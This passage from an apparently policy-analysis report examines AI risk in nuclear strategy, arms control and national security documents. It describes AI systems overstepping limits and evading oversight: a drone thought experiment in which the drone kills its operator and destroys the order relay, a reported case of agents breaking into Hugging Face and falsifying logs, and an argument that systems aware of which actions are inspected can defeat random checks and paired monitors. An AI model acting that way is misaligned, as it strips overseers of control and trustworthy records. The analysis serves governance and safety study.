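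Those models are now very old. Kenneth Payne, who considers AI the second true revolution in strategy, ran a newer experiment for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two did not have to match, so Payne could see when a model was bluffing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. In August 2026 *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extended this kind of test to decisions about proliferation and arms control.

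A simulation can show that a model is not cautious by default, or that a detail such as a deadline changes its choices, but not how often a government using the same model would go to war. The designers decide which actions are available, and nobody dies if a player chooses the worst one. The models were also trained on many novels and strategy books in which crises escalate.

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Reid Pauly's study of Cold War war games found that American officials and strategists were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models seem less reluctant, although the games differed too much for an exact comparison.

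*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that the danger is not AI escaping human control, but officials mistaking fluent text for judgment and handing over decisions about war. This is a strong form of accident theory in which the weak point is automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's answer. Payne's results are compatible with it, because a model that recommends a nuclear strike may just be a poor adviser. A transcript cannot show whether anything more is going on. A better test would be to correct the model and see whether the same tendency returns in another form.

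### Repairs that stop working

The Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado did not serve any aim the system had. Because a malfunction is unrelated to any aim, engineers can repair it once they find the cause, or an operator can guard against it. A system that pursues an unwanted aim, however, may keep pursuing it after a repair, and may find a way around the repair if it can work out what the repair does.

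In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a drone trained to earn points by destroying air-defence sites. In his story, the drone killed its operator for withholding permission to strike. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton soon said that he had described a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence about real drones, and the 2026 incidents involving AI agents are a better source. But it describes the problem accurately. The penalty was a sensible fix, yet the drone's goal still gave it a reason to find another way around the operator.

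*AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, groups specification problems and brittleness as safety risks and calls safety failures unintended. A specification problem occurs when designers give a system the wrong objective, while a brittle system fails in conditions it was not built for. The grouping makes sense for assigning blame, but for planning repairs it combines two different problems, because a system with the wrong objective might resist being repaired. Many such systems, though, are too simple to detect a repair and behave much like ordinary faulty machines.

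The difference between random faults and deliberate evasion is clearest in testing. Suppose a system goes wrong in 1 per cent of its actions and inspectors check one action in ten at random. The chance that they have seen no fault is about 35 per cent after 1,000 actions and falls to about half of 1 per cent after 5,000, so longer testing helps. But if the system can tell which actions the inspectors will check and misbehaves only in the others, they will see no faults however long the test runs, and a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Extra safeguards become less useful for the same reason. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only 1 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but a system that knows what both overlook can misbehave only where neither will catch it.

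Accident theory still explains a fair amount of the problem, including how a system could acquire an unwanted aim unnoticed and why a military under pressure might ignore the warning signs. Its advice to loosen the coupling, by adding delays and keeping the means to disconnect, helps against both kinds of failure. But the theory doesn't account for a component that responds to the safeguards. The US military already plans for adversaries who adapt in this way, though they are outside the weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the causes of failure listed in the 2012 directive include human error, faulty code and cyberattacks by enemy hackers, who can adapt to repairs.

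The nearest military precedent for an AI system with unwanted aims is a disobedient subordinate. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks, partly to stop the troops or allies holding them from using them without permission. Political scientists such as Peter Feaver have since studied how civilian leaders supervise officers who may have their own preferences and know when somebody is checking. Their research fits such an AI system better than the study of reactors does, but it is about people, whom a government can promote, court-martial or persuade.

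The older theory is probably enough for most current weapons, and a government that neglected Patriot-style errors to prepare for drones that scheme would have the wrong priorities. But it is difficult to write one rule that covers both kinds of failure. CSIS reports that NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and "take corrective action". That is a sound engineering standard for a faulty radar classifier, but if a system can anticipate the correction, passing the test once would not prove that it could be corrected again.

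## What do arms control and nonproliferation models assume about controlling AI?

Most agreements that limit weapons rest on the controllability assumption, which is that whoever holds a technology controls it. Arms control limits what states build, deploy or use, while nonproliferation tries to keep a weapon from reaching new owners. In both, a government makes a promise, and inspectors or rival governments check whether it complies. Writers who want similar agreements for AI have argued at length about whether rivals could check such promises. They have paid less attention to whether a government could keep its promise if its own AI systems did not follow orders.

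### What inspectors count

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency plans these checks around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, so the 8 kg figure allows for some waste in manufacturing. Inspectors compare an operator's records with what they find. For material that is nearly ready for use in weapons, they aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month.

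This system depends on several facts about nuclear material. Inspectors can measure it by weighing and sampling. It stays where its owner puts it and never acts by itself. It belongs to a state, or to a company under a state's authority, and a state can sign a treaty and be punished for breaking it. Inspectors can tell it from ordinary civilian goods, because few businesses handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Breaking the rules tends to leave evidence. In 2003, IAEA swabs in Iran picked up particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Later tests mostly supported that explanation, but the particles still helped to expose a foreign supply network.

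None of these facts holds perfectly even for nuclear material. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and frequent stocktaking. Before 1991, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme because they checked only what Iraq had declared. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology through a network of private suppliers. Governments responded to each failure with more measurement, more access or tighter export laws, which worked reasonably well because the material itself does not act to evade controls.

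### Chips, weights and agents

An agreement on AI could cover chips, model weights or AI agents. Chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI systems, and weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. The assumptions behind nuclear agreements fit chips best and agents worst.

| Premise | Chips | Model weights | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
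| Inspectors can count it | Yes, apart from smuggled ones | No, because a copy leaves the original in place | Hardly, since one set of weights can run as thousands of agents |
| It stays put | Mostly, in large data centres | Only while the owner keeps thieves out | Not if it can reach a network |
| It obeys its holder | Yes | Yes, as a stored file | Usually, but not reliably |
| A bindable state is behind it | Usually, through companies | Not once anyone can download it | Possibly not |
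| It differs from civilian goods | No | No | No |
| Cheating leaves evidence | Often, in purchases and power use | Very little | In logs, which an agent may alter |

Chips are the only one of the three that an inspector could treat much like uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government that agreed to destroy such a model could delete every copy it knew about and still be unable to prove that none remained. Anyone who has downloaded an openly released model already has a copy that no treaty partner controls.

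Nuclear treaties rest on the unstated assumption that states control their own warheads. Suppose two governments agree to keep their AI agents out of each other's power grids, and one sincerely orders its agents to comply. An agent that its developers trained to complete tasks regardless of the consequences might enter the other country's grid anyway. The injured government would find a real breach, but penalizing the government that gave the order would not bring the agent back under control.

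Agents can also tamper with evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. IAEA inspectors also deal with falsified records, but only people falsify them, because plutonium cannot act on its own.

### The dead zone

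In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is hard to bring under arms control. Their explanation depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which they call distinguishability, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. It does not rely on any claim that AI might disobey.

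Aircraft and ships pose few problems for arms control because their military versions look different from civilian ones. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is confined to a narrow field. An inspector can examine a nuclear power station closely and learn almost nothing about the host country's tanks or aircraft, and Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states accepted such intrusive inspections. Military and civilian uses of AI are also hard to tell apart, and AI is present nearly everywhere. Any inspection close enough to catch cheating would probably expose algorithms, training data and how an army uses them. A rival could exploit all of this, so states prefer to compete. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widespread, and conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail for the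 most general models whatever the political climate.

They therefore give up on limiting AI itself and look at the weapons that use it. The internal combustion engine made military vehicles easier to distinguish from civilian ones, whereas digital computing made military and civilian technology harder to tell apart. Without intervention, AI will probably make this harder still, because an uncrewed warship needs no cabins or life support and can pass for a cargo vessel, and software can turn a delivery drone into an attack drone in hours. But governments can also create differences. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos in remote places, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. Neither choice was made for arms control, but together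 they made the missiles easy to distinguish from space rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members would put verifiable watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and design it so that people can follow its reasoning. They would also withhold military AI from countries that refused these standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes safeguards a condition of nuclear trade. Vaynman and Volpe argue that one dominant state could not impose these standards, because US chip controls did not stop Chinese firms such as DeepSeek from building competitive models, and that a deal between two powers would leave out too many others.

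Companies might join for money. Vaynman and Volpe point out that certified timber sells at a premium, and that US chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when they stood to lose as much as $600 million a year if the United States stayed out. Governments can also lower the cost of compliance, as they do by providing customs services for the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

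The watermark can identify a system as military, but a cheat would leave it off, so its absence does not show that a system is civilian. Checking unmarked systems would require the same intrusive inspections that put AI in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe partly anticipate this problem. They say the cartel could work only if a secret lead would be short and bring limited gains, if blurring the line between military and civilian AI gave no lasting military advantage, and if the rules did not reveal valuable company secrets. They accept that otherwise the incentive to cheat might be too strong for anyone to agree.

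The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose also regulates the distinction between military and civilian AI, but loss of control is more likely to start elsewhere. The agents in the Hugging Face case came from a commercial laboratory's models. Under the proposed rules, civilian AI could remain opaque. Military systems would have to show their reasoning so that rivals could recognise them, which might also make them easier to supervise.

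In a 2019 article, Matthijs Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear weapons. The first two give reason for hope about politics. States do not always acquire every weapon they could build, and shared norms can slow a weapon's spread once institutions support them. Organised groups of experts can also persuade governments to negotiate, as scientists did during the Cold War. The third lesson applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Maas concluded that many military AI systems will remain prone to such accidents, so promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate.

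The last of these lessons partly undercuts the other two. A norm can lead a government to hold back a weapon it controls, and experts can help it write the rules, but neither prevents an accident with a system already in use. Norms would do more good earlier, by discouraging governments from deploying such systems at all. Vaynman and Volpe could accept this and still doubt that a rival could verify that a government had complied.

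### Limits on computing power

Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. People who want to verify limits on computing power disagree, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

The size of a large training run helps their case. American lawmakers have used 10^26 calculations as a threshold for regulating AI models. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and might average 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, finishing such a run in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, drawing about 20 megawatts before cooling. A rival could look for chip purchases on that scale, and for the power connections, perhaps even by satellite.

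A finished model is far harder to find than a training run. The trillion-weight model described above would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, so the hardware for one training run could hold more than 2,000 copies. An inspector who watched only large clusters would notice the training but might miss a stolen or escaped copy on a couple of racks. A threshold based on chip counts would also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the number of chips required would fall from 29,000 to about 1,100 in three years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall this way, so AI inspectors would have no stable equivalent of the 8 kg threshold.

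Mauricio Baker concluded from nuclear verification in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI that needs thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That preparation had to include ways to inspect hardware without revealing secrets. Baker and other researchers later described six fairly independent ways to check large-scale AI work, using security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. They warned that engineers had yet to build or test much of this equipment.

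Vaynman and Volpe assume that an inspector must see what the AI does, while Baker hopes that a device can confirm a narrow fact, such as how much computing a site has done, and keep the rest private. If engineers can build such a device, chips may not belong in the dead zone. The dispute is partly about engineering, and only a working device that both sides trusted would settle it.

Neither government will rely on a monitoring chip that the other made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording a whole cluster's traffic at the data centre's link to the outside world. The record gives raw evidence of computing use, but inspectors would still need other methods to confirm that the computing was what the operator claimed and that the rules allowed it. The record would presumably include traffic the operator never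 intended, so it might also help investigators trace a system that had copied itself out. Few other arms control proposals would work if the operator did not control the AI.

By mid-2026, the field had produced several designs for controlling AI but no agreement to use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged hardware-level controls feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classified verification and enforcement methods, and cited tools for locating chips and identifying data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addressed the harder problem of verifying limits on research, which may need far fewer chips than training a large model. It warned that governments could misuse verification tools and that published verification research could help evaders.

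### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that cannot verify restraint might try to enforce it by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is an AI executive who later became Meta's chief AI officer. They reject electricity as the main comparison for AI in favor of nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which they say better captures the danger.

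Hendrycks and his co-authors begin, much as Waltz did, from anarchy among states, which leads each to guard its relative power. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might give one state a "strategic monopoly on power" that even nuclear weapons could not balance. A rival would rather sabotage the project than accept that, and could start by covertly spoiling a training run, then move on to physical attacks on data centres. Because every government knows this, each should be deterred from seeking such a monopoly. They think that the leading powers are already in this situation and that governments can make it more stable by agreeing on escalation ladders, making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities.

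The remaining two parts of their strategy deal with other threats. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips as they track uranium, developers would guard their models' weights, and companies would refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA-synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. Competitiveness means adopting AI in the armed forces, making chips domestically in case a crisis cuts off supplies from Taiwan, writing legal rules for AI agents, and keeping society stable as automation spreads.

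The strategy fits the assumptions behind nuclear arms control best when it deals with chips, because data centres stay in place and can be bombed, and chip shipments can be traced. To control model weights, it relies on companies keeping them secret from determined spies, and secrecy is pointless once a company has released a model openly.

Unlike most deterrence theorists, Hendrycks and colleagues name uncontrolled AI as a threat alongside rival states and terrorists. They argue that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing to develop it endangers every other state, and that rivals may sabotage a project because they fear either this loss of control or the project's success. This improves on the usual bargaining models because a rival's interest in stopping a reckless project does not depend on who would win a war.

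However, the threat of sabotage works only by influencing the government that runs the project. Suppose that government values success at 1, sabotage at −0.5 and giving up at 0. If it is sure it can control the AI, the chance of sabotage has to exceed about 67 per cent before it gives up. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control, an outcome it values at −3, completing the project is worth 0.6 on average and a 55 per cent chance of sabotage is enough. So the governments that worry least about losing control are the hardest to deter, although their projects may be the most dangerous.

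The threat of sabotage is largely useless after an AI system has escaped. A system spread across stolen or rented computers in several countries would keep running even if someone destroyed the data centre where it was trained. A company could also lose control of a system in routine testing, without any bid for dominance and with no sign beforehand that would justify sabotage.

The threat could also make accidents more likely. A government that fears an attack has reasons to hide its projects and scatter its hardware, which would make dangerous projects harder for outsiders to spot. Sabotage that corrupted a training run without stopping it might leave the developer with a less predictable model. A developer whose run failed might not know whether a bug or a rival caused the failure.

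Karl Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues adds that threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Retaliation in kind may also not frighten a state that is losing the race and would gladly lose some of its own AI capacity if its rival lost some too. Mueller notes that a state can make escalation look more likely by putting vulnerable assets near civilians, which is the opposite of Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build data centres far from cities. An owner that wants to prevent any attack gains from raising the stakes, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to be possible without starting a war.

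Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to recognise that deterrence does not solve the whole problem, since they list steering "a population of rapidly evolving AIs" among the open-ended problems that purely technical fixes cannot solve. Wang went further in a November 2026 essay, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, in which he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, governments would have to agree not to build such a system, and a threat of sabotage could at most help enforce that agreement.

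### Accidents as a shared enemy

Diplomats already have models for dangers that no government wants. One is the confidence-building measure, a step such as a hotline or advance notice that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971 the two enemies, accepting that they might not always control their own weapons, promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.

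After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, by which time a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a broader agreement, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A member state whose accident may spread radiation across a border must promptly tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the likely course of the accident and the weather. These duties cover the state's own facilities and those of companies under its jurisdiction. Members may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

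The convention's parties are states, but it does not assume that they control the danger. It therefore suits loss of control better than most of the treaties AI writers cite. It also requires much less than disarmament does, because a government can report an accident without revealing its best model or giving up a lead.

Radiation is easier to report than an AI incident. Fallout comes from a fixed source and decays, and other countries can measure it. An AI agent might move between countries and hide what it has done, and the company that built it may not know it has escaped. The Soviet delay in reporting Chernobyl also shows that governments may not meet a duty to notify when admitting an accident is embarrassing. Moscow had a reason to speak because its neighbours had radiation detectors, but governments have no equally dependable way to detect AI incidents.

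A warning can also be a lie, since a state that deliberately attacked a rival could call the attack an accident. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion came from a runaway agent rather than an order. Its rival would send a warning in 80 per cent of real accidents, and in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks as a cover story. After receiving a warning, the government should put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent. That increase is large enough to be useful before anyone retaliates, but the government would still be far from certain. Sharing technical details that the recipient can check would help more than a warning alone.

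In 2023, a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab proposed confidence-building measures for AI, including hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and joint testing exercises. Two governments have since shown interest only in the least demanding of these measures.

### The US-China channel

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during an eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.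 Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two agreements but used the term AI.

Trump and Xi's agreement to set up an AI safety channel limits neither country's AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology while the country led China by at least a year. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

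The proposed agenda for the US-China AI dialogue goes beyond states. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent also said that each country should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release.

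Much of the system for sharing AI alerts between the United States and China is not yet in place. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier and perhaps more frequent warnings than Chan's, which might be met only after the damage. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still due and that it was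 unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Competition continued in the meantime. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Four days later Bessent said that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The agreement he described is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that it appeared in no written statement from the talks.

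Even a written version would cover only operations that armed forces launch, not an AI agent that broke into a network during a company's tests. The incident channel is meant for such a case, but it works only if someone notices the break-in and decides to call. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, officials will find it hard to say what should trigger a call.

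## How do national security commissions and strategies describe AI risk?

Most government documents on AI and security describe a rival state as the main danger, and AI as something rivals compete for or attack with. National strategies rarely mention loss of control over AI. Technical agencies discuss it more often, and it began to appear in US policy in autumn 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. The documents can be compared by asking who they treat as the dangerous actor, what they call AI, which risks they name and in what order, and whether they attach any measure to loss of control.

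### The commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and it published its *Final Report* in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote the strategy of deterrence by sabotage, chaired the commission, with Robert Work as vice chair. In the executive summary, the commissioners called AI technologies "the most powerful tools in generations". They wrote that AI was not comparable even to electricity, but used Thomas Edison's description of electricity to explain AI. They worried most that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. Their next concern was Russia, followed by rogue states, terrorists and criminals with cheap deepfakes and drones.

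NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* lists five threats: information operations, harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and biotechnology. A footnote defines a threat as "an adversary capability paired with a vulnerability". This definition excludes harm without an adversary, whereas Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, leaves room to argue about whether a machine could have something like intent.

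The commissioners knew that AI systems could go badly wrong, and cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure theirs. But the failures they describe under the fourth threat are all attacks on the AI system, by someone who poisons the training data, steals the model or feeds it misleading inputs. They recommended that teams of testers try to make AI systems "violate rules for appropriate behavior". Such tests might also reveal a system that broke the rules unprompted, though that was not their stated purpose.

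The commission discussed unreliable systems elsewhere, under the heading of "justified confidence". It argued that if AI systems often fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. It asked for more research on robustness, better testing and senior officials responsible for the issue. These are sensible measures against errors like those of the Patriot batteries in 2003, but the commission justified them by arguing that unreliability hinders adoption, and it thought that facing AI-equipped enemies without AI was "an invitation to disaster".

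The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) came closest to describing a danger that nobody intends in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, which warned that unchecked use of such weapons could escalate a conflict by accident. Even here, the commission attributed part of the danger to other countries, since it saw little evidence that US competitors had equally rigorous procedures. It opposed a global ban on the weapons. Its first recommendation was that Washington publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but thought they would calm each side's fear that the other was automating its launch decisions. They added in a footnote that a leader who trusts machines more than officers to carry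 out a launch order might automate anyway. Biden and Xi made a similar pledge in 2024.

Another footnote endorses using AI in early warning to check sensors against one another and weed out false alarms. AI might well do that, but safeguards against false alarms can also cause accidents, as when a B-52 sent to guard against them crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with nuclear weapons aboard.

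### From leadership to dominance

Later American documents still focus on the rival, though they differ in how much attention they give to other concerns. According to The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge*, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) aimed to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security, and to build international agreement on governing it. *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, highlights the memorandum's warning about "losing ground to strategic competitors".

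The memorandum also directed the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the making of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The last two go beyond misuse because they concern what the model might do without much help, as well as what its user might do. The measure was small, but few American strategy documents before autumn 2026 came as close to addressing loss of control.

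A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The recommendation treats AGI as something the Pentagon could acquire, much as it acquired the bomb, and does not address what the government would do if the system it acquired was hard to direct.

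The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with President Trump's statement that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The risks it describes are mostly those of misuse. Cybersecurity Dive names cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and reports that a government centre evaluates frontier models together with their developers. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the plan's admission that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks in the near future. IAPS, a policy research institute, noted that agencies were also to monitor foreign frontier AI projects.

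The White House plan does recommend more research on interpretability, AI control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, placed this recommendation "at the heart" of the plan. That overstates its importance, since it is one of more than 90, and most of the others are about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. The plan justifies the research much as the 2021 commission justified its tests, on the grounds that a system is hard to use in defence if people can't predict what it will do. Research that lets engineers see why a model does something would be useful whatever the reason for funding it.

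The documents that followed mostly treated AI as a field in which the United States should lead. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 called for American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to lead the world. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order describes the country as being in a decisive race. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treated "imperfect alignment" as a risk worth taking for speed. The phrase "imperfect alignment" could refer to AI systems that don't quite do what people want, or only to disagreement between offices.

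The intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment gave AI a prominent place. QOSHE's *AI Is Top National Security Concern of 2026, Intelligence Community Says* (2026) reports that the assessment highlighted two dangers, the spread of false information and the strengthening of adversaries' military programmes. Both are things people do with AI, so a reader could accept the headline without considering that an AI system might act on its own.

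In June 2026 Trump signed an order meant to promote AI innovation and security. It directs agencies to strengthen their AI-enabled cyber defences and work with industry (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The text promises to harden American computers against "external threats" and to stop adversaries from stealing American inventions (Federal Register, 2026). But an AI agent that leaves its test environment is, at least at first, a threat from inside the company that built it, and defences against external threats may not detect it.

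The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) followed in August. It names four geopolitical challenges and attributes all of them to "potential adversaries", who invest in advanced technology, seek ways around American military strength, try to disrupt supply chains, and steal. It lists AI and autonomy beside submarines and space as areas in which the armed forces should hold an advantage. The strategy says that the technology shortens the time for decisions and that the implications of some fast-moving technologies remain very uncertain. Those implications could include loss of control, but the wording is too broad to tell. By the time the strategy was published, OpenAI had traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

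### Britain, China and Canada

The pattern also appears outside the United States, where it is clearer that different offices of one state can describe AI differently. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 treated Russia as the most pressing threat and China as a sophisticated, long-term challenge. It made a shift towards AI and autonomy an immediate priority for the armed forces, and the government put more than £1 billion towards a digital network linking sensors to weapons.

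Four months earlier, British ministers had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June. The announcements alone suggest that Britain's concern had shifted from AI systems themselves to criminals who use them.

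The new name changed how the institute presented itself to the public, and probably to Washington, but its staff went on studying loss of control. Its 2025 research agenda covered autonomous systems as well as misuse, and included methods for controlling a model that might be working against its developers. In July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, with partners in several countries. In July 2026 it found that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions against real targets.

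China's white paper on national security, published in May 2025, defines security broadly to include the economy, culture, technology and other areas. It treats political security, above all the leadership of the Communist Party, as the foundation. The dangerous actors it describes are outside powers that want to contain China and people at home who might help them. It presents AI as one of several new technologies that bring both opportunities and dangers.

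A technical committee wrote the other main Chinese text, the AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in September 2024. It lists faults in the technology, such as opaque models and bad data, then dangers in use, ending with the possibility that AI might one day gain resources for itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The committee advised users in important sectors not to depend wholly on AI decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods. A second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Chinese officials were more explicit about this risk than the White House was in the same period.

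Two words in the Chinese texts are ambiguous. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator's choice can make a document about faulty software sound like one about enemies. "Controllable" can mean that people can stop a system, but Chinese officials also use it for technology that foreigners can't cut off, so a call for controllable AI may be about American chip restrictions.

Canada is a useful comparison because it has little chance of dominating AI and so less reason to write about winning. Its cyber security centre's assessment for 2025 and 2026 still begins with state adversaries, chiefly China, followed by Russia and Iran, before turning to criminals. It describes AI as making their attacks cheaper and more effective. The Canadian government also founded an AI safety institute in November 2024, which joined Britain's alignment fund. Because Canada's threat assessment treats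 AI as a tool even though the country isn't seeking supremacy, rivalry between great powers can't fully explain that framing.

### Where the pattern breaks

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing. The one-page accord calls for companies to set up internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

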